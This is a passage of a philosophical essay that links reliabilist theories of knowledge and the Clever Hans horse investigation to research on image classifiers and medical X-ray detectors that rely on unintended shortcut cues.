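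Other accounts of belief require less. On a *dispositional* account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true. On a *functional* account, a belief is a state that perception produces and that combines with desires to guide action. A dog that waits under a tree because it wants the cat can satisfy either account without giving any reasons. The pigeons may satisfy them too, since they want food and peck the button that brings it. A bare classifier does not obviously satisfy either account, because it has no desires and its output does not affect anything else it does.

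Dretske's version is more permissive. He held that an internal state can acquire the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* it indicates that thing. Training a classifier is at least similar, since it strengthens whatever internal states help to produce the correct labels. But it is unclear what those states then have the function of indicating. If a network sorts slides by how dark they are, perhaps it represents "dark" rather than "malignant". An experiment that identified the cue would then also bear on whether the system had any belief about the target.

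Armstrong's comparison of beliefs to thermometer readings, which he set out in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* in 1973, is a reply to the demand for reasons. A good thermometer is in a condition that guarantees a correct reading, while a broken one might show the right temperature by coincidence. Armstrong thought that beliefs we do not infer from other beliefs amount to knowledge in a similar way. A person's true belief that a thing is $J$ is knowledge if the person is in some condition $H$ for which this is a law of nature:

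$$\text{for all } x \text{ and } y:\ \text{if } Hx, \text{ then (if } x \text{ believes that } y \text{ is } J, \text{ then } y \text{ is } J)$$

The person doesn't need to know anything about $H$ or the law. Truetemp seems to meet the requirement. If $H$ is the condition of having a working tempucomp, then whenever he is in $H$ and believes that it is 104 degrees, it is. Armstrong's model therefore implies that he knows the temperature, and anyone who agrees with Lehrer that he doesn't has to reject the model.

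Taken literally, the law allows no exceptions, so a chick sexer who is right 98% of the time would not qualify unless $H$ excluded the difficult birds. Deciding what to include in $H$ raises the same problem as choosing a reference class. The model doesn't help a bare classifier much either, because Armstrong compares the thermometer's reading to a *belief*. The formula doesn't require reasons, but it applies only to something that already has beliefs.

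### How common such knowledge is

Brandom calls cases of reliability without reasons "essentially fringe phenomena". Freedman disagrees, although she accepts that nobody could be super blindsighted about everything. It doesn't follow that such cases are rare, because many people could each have a few beliefs of this kind.

Freedman argues that survivors of sexual violence often hold reliable beliefs without knowing what those beliefs are based on. In one of her examples, a woman will not stay in a room with her father unless someone else is there. She is sure she would be in danger but can't explain why, and she may be unable to recall what he did. Some theorists hold that trauma overwhelms the mind so completely that the event is never available to memory. Others, with whom Freedman sides, hold that the victim detaches herself from the event, which separates the memory from her conscious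 ones, though she may eventually recover it. Even survivors who do remember have reason to doubt themselves when the people around them deny that such violence is common. Freedman cites Canadian figures according to which 51% of women have experienced physical or sexual violence since the age of 16.

She concludes that justification is not necessary for knowledge. A true belief can qualify because a reliable process produced it or because the believer can defend it. She also points out that the survivor, unlike a thermometer, may one day recover the memory and give her reasons.

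Freedman's logical point against Brandom is sound, but her example is harder to assess. Much of her evidence that survivors form these beliefs reliably is evidence only that the beliefs are true. Violence against women is widespread, so a woman who concludes that the world is not safe is right. But reliability also depends on how often the same process leads to false beliefs, and one belief on Freedman's list, that strangers cannot be trusted, is false of most strangers. Psychologists disagree about whether people block out traumatic memories at all. These doubts don't much affect her example of the daughter, provided that the father's abuse caused the daughter's conviction.

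As a more ordinary example, most adults know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering who told them. Brandom could reply that they have a reason, because they know their memory for such facts is good. This reply doesn't work for the daughter in Freedman's example if she doubts her own reliability, so she is a better counterexample to Brandom's claim.

### Whether ordinary speakers require reliability

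The cases of Norman and Truetemp test whether reliability is enough for knowledge. Almost all epistemologists agree that it is at least necessary, and several reliabilists have claimed that ordinary judgments support their view. Turri's *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* tests that claim in nine online experiments with 1,262 participants.

The first five experiments used stories about a man called Alvin. In the second, he takes a test of his eyesight and reads the results, which correctly report that about 10% of his visual beliefs are true. Another group read the same story with 90% in place of 10%. Participants then chose whether Alvin "knows" or "only thinks" that the figure is right. The next three experiments concerned his reading, his memory for an errand and his memory for driving directions. For these four experiments, the table gives the share who said that he knew, in the versions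 where his belief was true. (The first experiment told a similar story about his eyesight but asked people how far they agreed that he knew. The 10% and 90% groups did not differ significantly there either.)

| Ability in the story | Reliable Alvin | Unreliable Alvin |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight (90% or 10% correct) | 87% | 75% |
| Reading (90% or 10% correct) | 74% | 74% |
| Memory for an errand | 88% | 86% |
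| Memory for directions | 80% | 77% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants had understood the stories, because they rated the unreliable Alvin as much less reliable. They were also not just calling every belief knowledge, since few of them said that Alvin knew when his belief was false. (The exception was the reliable Alvin in the eyesight story, where 39% did.)

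The later experiments were about Carolyn, who has a rare ability to read words that flash on a screen for 120 milliseconds. Most people get fewer than 1% of them right, while Carolyn gets 30% or 90%, depending on the version of the story. The word "corn" appears and she reports it correctly. In one experiment, about 80% of participants said of the 30% version that she knew the word if she had used her ability, compared with about 25% if she had "just guessed". Responses to the 30% and 90% versions differed little.

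Turri concludes that people care about ability, not reliability. He proposes *abilism*, the view that knowledge is true belief that comes from a person's cognitive ability, even if that ability produces more errors than truths. One of his experiments is also evidence that people don't treat safety as a requirement for knowledge. Participants tended to agree that Carolyn might have made a mistake if the screen had shown a different word, but they still said she knew this one.

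Reliability may matter slightly more than he allows. Eight of the experiments compared a reliable with an unreliable use of ability, and the reliable person scored higher in seven and the same in the eighth. Most groups had only about thirty people, so a small effect could easily fail to reach significance. But reliabilists predicted a large effect, and the results are clearly against that.

Carolyn's 30% is also far above chance, because she could have reported any of thousands of words and a pure guesser would almost never be right. A chick sexer who scored 30% would be below the 50% expected by chance. Participants who credited Carolyn with knowledge may have been responding to how far she beat chance, and Turri suggests that an ability might only need to beat chance. He also notes that his stories involve perception and memory, and that people may apply stricter standards to conclusions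 reached by reasoning.

The experiments don't show what ordinary speakers would say about Norman, because the stories leave open whether Carolyn has any reason to trust her reports. They also don't show that a classifier could know anything, because Turri's abilism still requires belief. But the full version of his theory requires only "thin" belief, which is roughly representing something and storing it as information. A machine could meet that condition more easily than Brandom's.

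## Clever Hans: finding the cue by changing the conditions

BonJour and Lehrer invented Norman and Truetemp, so they could stipulate where the characters' beliefs came from. With a real animal, researchers have to find this out by experiment. The most famous attempt involved Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), describes a horse named Hans whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, gave free shows with him in a courtyard around noon each day. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed able to find the factors of 28, tell the time, name musical notes, and spell words using a table that gave each letter a pair of numbers. Von Osten had taught him for four years with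 wooden pins and a counting frame, and rewarded him with bread and carrots.

Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten took no money, and Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. One of these questioners was Schillings, a zoologist and explorer who arrived as a sceptic and left convinced. People who were sure there was a signal disagreed about what it was. One blamed von Osten's slouch hat, another the way he put his hand into a pocket full of carrots, and others suggested smell or rays from the human brain.

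### The 1904 commission

In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to decide whether von Osten was using tricks. The circus manager, who knew the most about training animals, watched all of von Osten's body while each of the others watched a different part, and nobody saw a signal.

The commission concluded that Hans received no intentional help and no unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". It recommended further research and did not say that Hans could think, though many people took its conclusion that way. Stumpf later explained that he had left room for unintentional signs of an unfamiliar kind. He had a faint nasal whisper in mind, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed.

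The commission mostly watched for signals, but it also removed people who might be giving them. In one series, only von Osten and the circus manager stayed with the horse, to rule out accidental help from onlookers. Hans still got nearly everything right, but von Osten could have been the source. In another series, von Osten bent down behind a different questioner so that the horse couldn't see him, and Hans made very few mistakes. But the other questioner was in view, and the sums were simple enough for him to know the answers. In a third series, Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who did not know the number, came in and told the horse to do a calculation with it. In five such tests Hans nearly always tapped the original number, which was hard to interpret either way.

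### Questioners who did not know the answer

Stumpf began a longer investigation in October, and Pfungst ran the experiments. He first made sure that nobody present knew the answer. To test reading, for example, someone held up a number card so that only the horse could see it. The questioner then looked at the card and asked again. In one series with von Osten as the questioner, the first card was an 8, and Hans tapped 14 before von Osten had seen it and 8 afterward. For a 4, he tapped 8 and then 4. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, nobody could blame the failures on a tired or stubborn horse.

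| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In the addition task, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. A horse that could add would have done just as well whether or not anyone present knew the answer.

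Hans did better on calendar questions, giving the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out. But his keeper was standing nearby and said afterwards that he had known those four answers. When the experimenters chose dates further away, which the keeper couldn't work out either, Hans failed.

### Blinkers, distance and the movement of the head

These results showed that Hans got his answers from people, but not how. Pfungst therefore fitted him with large blinkers and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans strained so hard to look round that it was sometimes unclear whether he had seen the questioner. He answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests (6%) in which he certainly had not, 89% of the 56 in which he had, and 18% of the 11 doubtful ones. He wore the blinkers in all of these tests, so discomfort can't explain the difference.

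An earlier set of tests with smaller blinkers shows how easily a removal test can go wrong. Hans scored 24% when he could not see the questioner and 82% when he could. In 39 of the 108 tests, it was doubtful whether he could see the questioner, and in those he scored 72%. Counting the doubtful tests as unseen would raise the unseen score to about 53% and suggest that Hans could often answer correctly without seeing the questioner. Several observers made this mistake.

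Von Osten ran his own removal test by covering the horse's ears, because he believed that Hans heard questions even when the questioner only thought them. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when von Osten thought Hans couldn't hear, and none of 28 wrong when von Osten thought he could. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered. Von Osten's expectations had apparently changed the way he moved, and so changed the cues he gave Hans.

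Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans drew his foot back. In later laboratory recordings of other people, the jerk averaged about a millimetre. Von Osten's was probably no more than a fifth of that.

The horse might also have stopped first, with the questioner moving in response. To check, two observers with stopwatches timed the man's head and the horse's foot. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head moved first in between 74% and 100% of the tests in each series. But in Stumpf's first eight timings of von Osten, the head moved second every time. In Stumpf's next series, it moved first in only 48% of the tests, second in 22%, and at the same time as the foot in the rest. Pfungst attributed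 these results to how small von Osten's movements were and how much practice it took to see them.

Pfungst got much better evidence by moving on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until he had counted 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind came out the same way. Even when Pfungst asked no question and only lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests.

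Hans's accuracy also fell as the questioner moved farther away. He responded accurately at up to three and a half metres, got only a third of his answers right between four and four and a half, and got none right beyond that. Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, believing that the experimenters were testing the horse's hearing. Together with the results from the blinkers and the deliberate movements, the decline suggests that Hans was seeing a small movement, though on its own it would fit a faint sound equally well.

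Hans's cue was the movement of the questioner's head, so questioners could turn their backs on him and still get correct answers. Later accounts often get the cue wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of machine-learning research, says that Hans relied on facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

### Signals the questioners did not know they gave

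Pfungst got answers from Hans before learning about the signals, so he must have been giving them without knowing it. To find out whether other people did the same, he took the horse's place in a laboratory. Twenty-five people stood beside him, one at a time, and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand until he saw a final movement. All but two made the head movement. Only a few noticed themselves moving, and none worked out what he was watching for.

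He then asked twelve people to think of words such as "up", "left" or "yes", and guessed each word from tiny movements of their head and eyes. He was right in 73% of 350 trials. When he told people about these movements, they found it very difficult to stop making them.

This makes it much easier to believe that von Osten was honest. When Hans first failed with the blinkers on, von Osten flew into a rage at the horse, but the next day he was as sure of its intelligence as ever. When Stumpf told him the results, he forbade further experiments. Until Pfungst discovered the head movements, neither von Osten nor the other questioners knew the basis of the horse's success, even though they were producing the cue themselves.

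### What Hans detected

Hans was extremely good at detecting small movements, and Pfungst thought that nearly all the mistakes came from the questioners. In one sense Hans was also reliable at arithmetic. He was right about 90% of the time or more when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and at most 10% of the time otherwise. His reliability at arithmetic therefore depends on the reference class we choose, and von Osten's courtyard is a very favourable one.

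There is good reason to doubt that Hans's taps expressed beliefs about sums. If the signal came slightly late, he would already be lowering his foot for another tap, and he would stop in mid-air and pull it back. Pfungst concluded that the horse never knew in advance which tap would be the last, whereas an animal that had worked out the answer would have known. Hans may well have known something simpler, perhaps that the person beside him had moved, or that it was time to stop. If he did have beliefs about sums, they might even have been sensitive, because if the answer had been 8 instead of 7, the questioner would have expected 8 and moved one tap later.

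This also makes Hans much less useful than the pigeons that sorted tissue slides. A pathologist could learn something from a pigeon about a slide that nobody had diagnosed, whereas Hans's answers could only show what someone else in the courtyard already thought the answer was.

The best evidence against the cue explanation is a handful of cases in which Hans was right and the questioner was wrong. On 8 September, Count zu Castell, a member of the commission, asked for the date, thinking it was the 7th, and Hans tapped 8. Pfungst once asked for 16 minus 9, carelessly expecting 5, and Hans tapped 7. These look like conflict tests in which Hans relied on his own knowledge rather than on the questioner.

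Pfungst found records of only seven cases in which the horse seemed to correct a questioner's count. He attributed four to the questioner's poor concentration, which tends to delay the head movement by a tap or two, and said the other three were recorded in too little detail to explain. His explanation is partly guesswork, since nobody measured the questioners' head movements at the time. Still, a few striking coincidences are weak evidence against dozens of controlled failures, because people remember a horse correcting a count and forget many ordinary mistakes.

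The experiments do not show that horses cannot think about numbers. Stumpf drew a conclusion of that sort because four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought. Pfungst, more cautiously, warned against generalising from Hans, a domesticated animal that had lived an unnatural life, and said that nobody had yet suggested a suitable way to test animals for conceptual thinking.

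### Removal, conflict and retraining tests

The blinkers were a removal test, and bending forward for 20 taps after asking for 13 was a conflict test. We learn different things from the two tests. If performance collapses in a removal test, the system needed something the experimenter took away, though not necessarily the intended cue. The blinkers hid the whole questioner, so they could not show that the head mattered more than the hands. If performance holds up, the system can do without the missing cue, but it may have used it before.

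A conflict test shows which cue wins, but not whether the system can use the losing cue when the other one is missing.

A *retraining test* trains a new system on altered inputs and measures how well it learns. Levenson and colleagues ran one when they trained four more pigeons on images with a single hue. Such a test shows what information remains in the inputs, but not what the first system used. The same limit applies to training new models on filtered X-rays, and to the laboratory experiments in which a person took the horse's place. Those experiments showed that people's movements reveal the number they are thinking of, which would have been true even if Hans had been listening to their breathing.

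These tests can mislead. Suppose, for example, that half of all inputs are positive and half negative. Cue A matches the correct label 95% of the time and cue B matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Model 1 uses only A. Model 2 uses A when it is present and B otherwise. A model with no usable cue guesses and is right 50% of the time.

| Inputs | Model 1 | Model 2 | New model trained on these inputs |
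|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Without A | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Without B | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Without both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary accuracy test cannot tell the two models apart. Neither can a conflict test, because both follow A when the cues disagree. In the intact data this happens in 14% of cases:

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.14$$

A is correct in about 68% of these cases, so following it is the right policy. Training for accuracy on intact inputs therefore does not teach a model to prefer B, nor does it remove B as a fallback.

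Suppose an experimenter who has only Model 2 removes one cue at a time. Removing A lowers the score by five points and removing B doesn't change it, but removing both would lower it by 45 points. Testing one cue at a time can therefore miss a backup cue. It can also make the main cue look unimportant, because the backup takes over when the main cue is removed.

Retraining doesn't help with this. A new model trained without A scores 90% whichever original model it replaces, because B is still in the inputs. Someone who took this score as evidence about Model 1 would wrongly conclude that Model 1 could use B.

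How the experimenter removes A also matters. If she replaces it with random values instead of taking it out, Model 2 still receives a value for A and uses it, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as Model 1's. She can detect Model 2's reserve only by taking A out entirely.

Hans could also use the questioner's voice as something like a backup cue. In one of his acts, he fetched a cloth of a particular colour from a row by walking in the direction the questioner was facing. If he was about to pick up the wrong one, the questioner would call out "Wrong!" or name the colour, and he would move on to the next. In 103 tests with von Osten, Hans fetched the right cloth 37% of the time without such calls, and 54% of the time counting the tests in which calls had helped. Pfungst could steer the horse from yellow to red, then blue, then orange by voice alone, with his own back to the cloths.

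The tapping tests did not show this. Pfungst's shouts to stop tapping disturbed Hans in only 2 of 14 attempts. These results could easily have led someone to conclude that Hans didn't respond to voices.

### The classifier that read the tag

Researchers who study learned classifiers use the horse's name for a model that gets the right answer from an unintended cue. A well-known early example involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared an older type of image classifier with a deep (many-layered) neural network. Both were very accurate on the test photographs.

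To find out which parts of a photograph each system used, the researchers worked backwards from the classifier's score, dividing it among the pixels and displaying the shares as a heatmap. For some horse photographs, the network's heatmap picked out the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of almost 10,000 images, which also supplied the test photographs.

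A heatmap suggests which cue a classifier uses, but checking this requires changing the image. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". This conflict test is particularly convincing because the photograph contained no horse.

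The classifier had other cues for horses besides the tag, which was missing from about four-fifths of the horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heatmaps and found four ways the classifier recognised horse pictures. Two relied on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A third used the horse and rider, and the fourth used wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding event. Testing whether the classifier used the hurdles as a backup for the tag would require removing both from the same picture.

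The neural network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so the researchers had filled out the edges of photographs that weren't square. In pictures of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. People who looked through the heatmaps by hand had missed this, and it became apparent only when the program grouped the heatmaps. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's answers.

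### The same problem without labels

The horse classifier learned from labelled photographs. Many newer systems start with a model that learns, without labels for the final task, to represent similar inputs in similar ways. Other people then build classifiers on top of that model. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, showed that such a model can also pick up shortcuts, which may affect every classifier built on it.

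One of their examples used a model that had learned from a large collection of medical images. On top of it they trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 2,597 images without the disease from one archive and 535 images, some with it and some without, from another. After adjusting for the different numbers of positive and negative cases, its accuracy was 88.6%. But it got every image from the first archive right and wrongly gave a positive result for 40% of the healthy images from the second. A classifier that had merely learned to recognise the first archive would also have got all of its images right. (X-ray detectors that fail at another hospital can have a similar problem.)

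Heatmaps for pairs of images suggested that the problem began in the underlying model, which treated two COVID-19 images as similar partly because both had writing on them. That model was trained without diagnostic labels, so it could not have learned this cue from them.

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general-purpose image models. One, CLIP, which had learned by matching pictures to text, relied partly on a logo in the corner of garbage-truck photographs. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The other two relied on the people in fish photographs, who were often in the middle of the picture. In a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one model and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other.

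These drops are modest, so the shortcuts leave much of the accuracy unexplained. Part of the drops may also have other causes. The logo covers some of each picture, and fish may be harder to identify when someone is holding them. But an ordinary classifier trained with labels was generally more stable on the same sets, so these causes are less likely to explain the whole effect.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem more to the training method than to the data. CLIP's training rewards detecting writing in a picture, because writing helps to match the picture with its caption. The other two models learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops. More photographs would not necessarily solve the problem, since the training would still do little to make the model attend to the fish.

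Their last example was a program that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing each new image with pictures of good products. It counted differences in the fine grain of the background as well as defects. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smoothed out the fine grain, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The change worked as a removal test, although a factory might make this kind of improvement without expecting any effect.

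However, the missed defects don't show how much of its ability the program had lost. Smoothing lowered the scores of all the images, and if it had lowered them equally, the images' ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same. A lower threshold would then have caught the missed defects.

The paper claims to be the first to show Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in programs that look for unusual images. Every program in that study relied on the wrong features at least some of the time, each in its own way. Combining several programs reduced the problem.

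## X-ray detectors that fail at another hospital

The COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues tested did far better on one archive of chest X-rays than on another. Hospitals run into the same problem when they install a detector trained on another hospital's X-rays. This is a problem for reliabilists too, because a detector may be reliable at one hospital and unreliable at the next, and they have to say which hospitals count in judging its reliability.

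### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They tested each network on patients who were not in its training data, and used the Indiana X-rays only for external validation. The table gives the AUCs.

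| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. Their performance also dropped in Indiana, but not by a statistically significant amount. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

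The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled patients, much higher than on the patients of either hospital alone. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs of sick and healthy patients used to calculate the pooled AUC, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. A program could rank all of these pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Zech and colleagues tried such a program, which ignored the images, and its AUC was 0.861.

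To use this trick, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

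Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a detector built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

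These extra networks show that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but the pneumonia detectors might not have used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a detector on each set and tested it on other patients with the same split, and then on patients from Indiana.

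| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the detectors did at the hospitals whose X-rays they were trained on, but they did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, again because there were only 39 cases, but the gains at the training hospitals are hard to explain unless the detectors were recognising the hospital.

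### COVID-19 and the markers at the edge of the image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported accurate COVID-19 detectors trained on X-rays of sick patients from one source and healthy patients from another. Any difference between the two sources would separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. They used 408 COVID-19 images other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images without the disease from NIH. The detectors did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

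The researchers then trained detectors on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the sick and healthy patients came from the same region. These detectors also did well on their own data and poorly on the other set. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it could not be explained just by the Spanish patients who had tested positive without visible disease in their lungs.

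Heatmaps suggested that the detectors used the lungs to some extent, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture. To check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one. The detector's odds that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, more than in nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches. In the COVID-19 images, the patients' shoulders tended to be at the very top. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders there raised the odds about 700-fold. These results are for individual images, so they don't show how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

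External validation would not catch every such shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women were infected everywhere, a detector could become more accurate at every hospital by identifying men. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with detecting a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A detector that relies on the tube may work at any hospital, but it will miss untreated patients.

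### Knees, beer and refried beans

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*. The predictions were far from perfect. A later commentary, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate. A knee X-ray shouldn't show whether someone eats beans, and Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks relied instead on things like differences between X-ray machines and markers of the clinic. If people near one clinic eat fewer beans, for example, a network that recognises the clinic will do better than chance.

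The researchers tried to remove these cues but had little success, because the networks learned others instead. Hill said a network could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray. The networks in this test were retrained, so the original ones may not have been using those other cues.

Testing whether a network can predict from knee X-rays if patients eat beans is a useful check on a collection of images. Eating beans leaves little or no trace in the knee, so the accuracy gives an idea of how well a network can predict from the circumstances of the X-ray alone. A network that predicted arthritis from the same images could owe part of its accuracy to those circumstances, and people would be less likely to suspect this because arthritis does show in a knee.

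### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

These studies used a fairly old type of network, but newer models still have the problem. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) says it is still difficult to get chest X-ray models to work across institutions. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes developers who train tuberculosis and pneumonia detectors at a large hospital and send them to district hospitals or mobile screening units. If the large hospital's scanners stamp a code in the corner of every image, the detector may learn to rely on the code and then fail at a clinic whose scanners don't add one.

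The newest general-purpose models also use signs of medical care. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that handles both text and pictures had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

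Shortcuts are more common in some image collections than in others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found differences in the collection that computer scientists had assembled, but none in the three that medical professionals had curated. *Mask of Truth* used removal tests, covering parts of each image and measuring the AUC. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The paper warns that the glaucoma result is only partly reassuring, since a network can use the right part of the eye but rely on the wrong feature of it.

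*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may also contain information about the hospital without using it, and describes an experiment by Zhang with UNI, a large model for microscope images of tissue. Zhang filtered the model's internal representation of the images to remove signs of the hospital. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the information about disease therefore doesn't depend on recognising the hospital, though a classifier built on the unfiltered model could still have used both. The review adds that filtering can do harm, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their scanners.

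### Barn facades and nested counties

Is a detector like the one trained at NIH and Mount Sinai reliable? Philosophers had already faced a similar question about Henry, who points at the only real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. Alvin Goldman used the case in 1976 against theories that count a belief as knowledge if the fact caused it in the right way. The barn causes Henry's belief that it is a barn, yet most philosophers deny that he knows this. A reliabilist can explain their verdict by saying that looking is not a reliable way to identify barns in that county.

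Robert Brandom asked why the county should be the area that counts. *Inferentialism and knowledge* (Zalabardo, 2017) quotes his version, in which the county contains 999 facades and one real barn, so Henry is unreliable there. He is reliable across the state, because its other 99 counties have only real barns. He is unreliable across the country, because the rest of it is full of facades, but reliable across the world, where real barns are much more common than fake ones. Brandom concludes that whether Henry is reliable is clear once we choose an area, but that nothing in the world makes one of the areas the correct choice.

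The same thing can happen to a detector. Suppose it reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray has a metal token in the corner. At the hospital that trained it, technicians put the token on 1,000 X-rays a year, and 900 of those patients have pneumonia. The other nine hospitals in its network also use the token 1,000 times a year each, but only 10% of those patients have pneumonia. The country has 99 other networks of ten hospitals, and every hospital in them has the same token count and pneumonia rate as the original. The table compares this detector with Henry, assuming that every county has 1,000 barns or facades and every state has 100 counties.

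| Henry | Share of "barns" that are real | Detector | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 0.1% | One hospital | 90% |
| State | 99% | Network | 18% |
| Country | 2% | Country | 89% |

Henry and the detector are the same in every row. The network's manager and the country's health minister could disagree about whether the software is reliable, even though both have correct figures.

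A real example is the detector that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals. Its AUC is 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, but 0.931 for the two together, so pooling the hospitals makes it look better than it is at either one. The higher figure partly reflects the detector's ability to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. A doctor at Mount Sinai never has to do that, so the higher figure is no use to her.

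### How wide a range to count

Zalabardo thinks Brandom's question has a principled answer. Henry's belief is at risk because he might have been standing in front of a facade, and he was much more likely to end up in front of some facades than others. We should therefore count every facade in the world, but weight each one by how likely Henry was to be in front of it. For simplicity, Zalabardo lets this likelihood depend only on distance.

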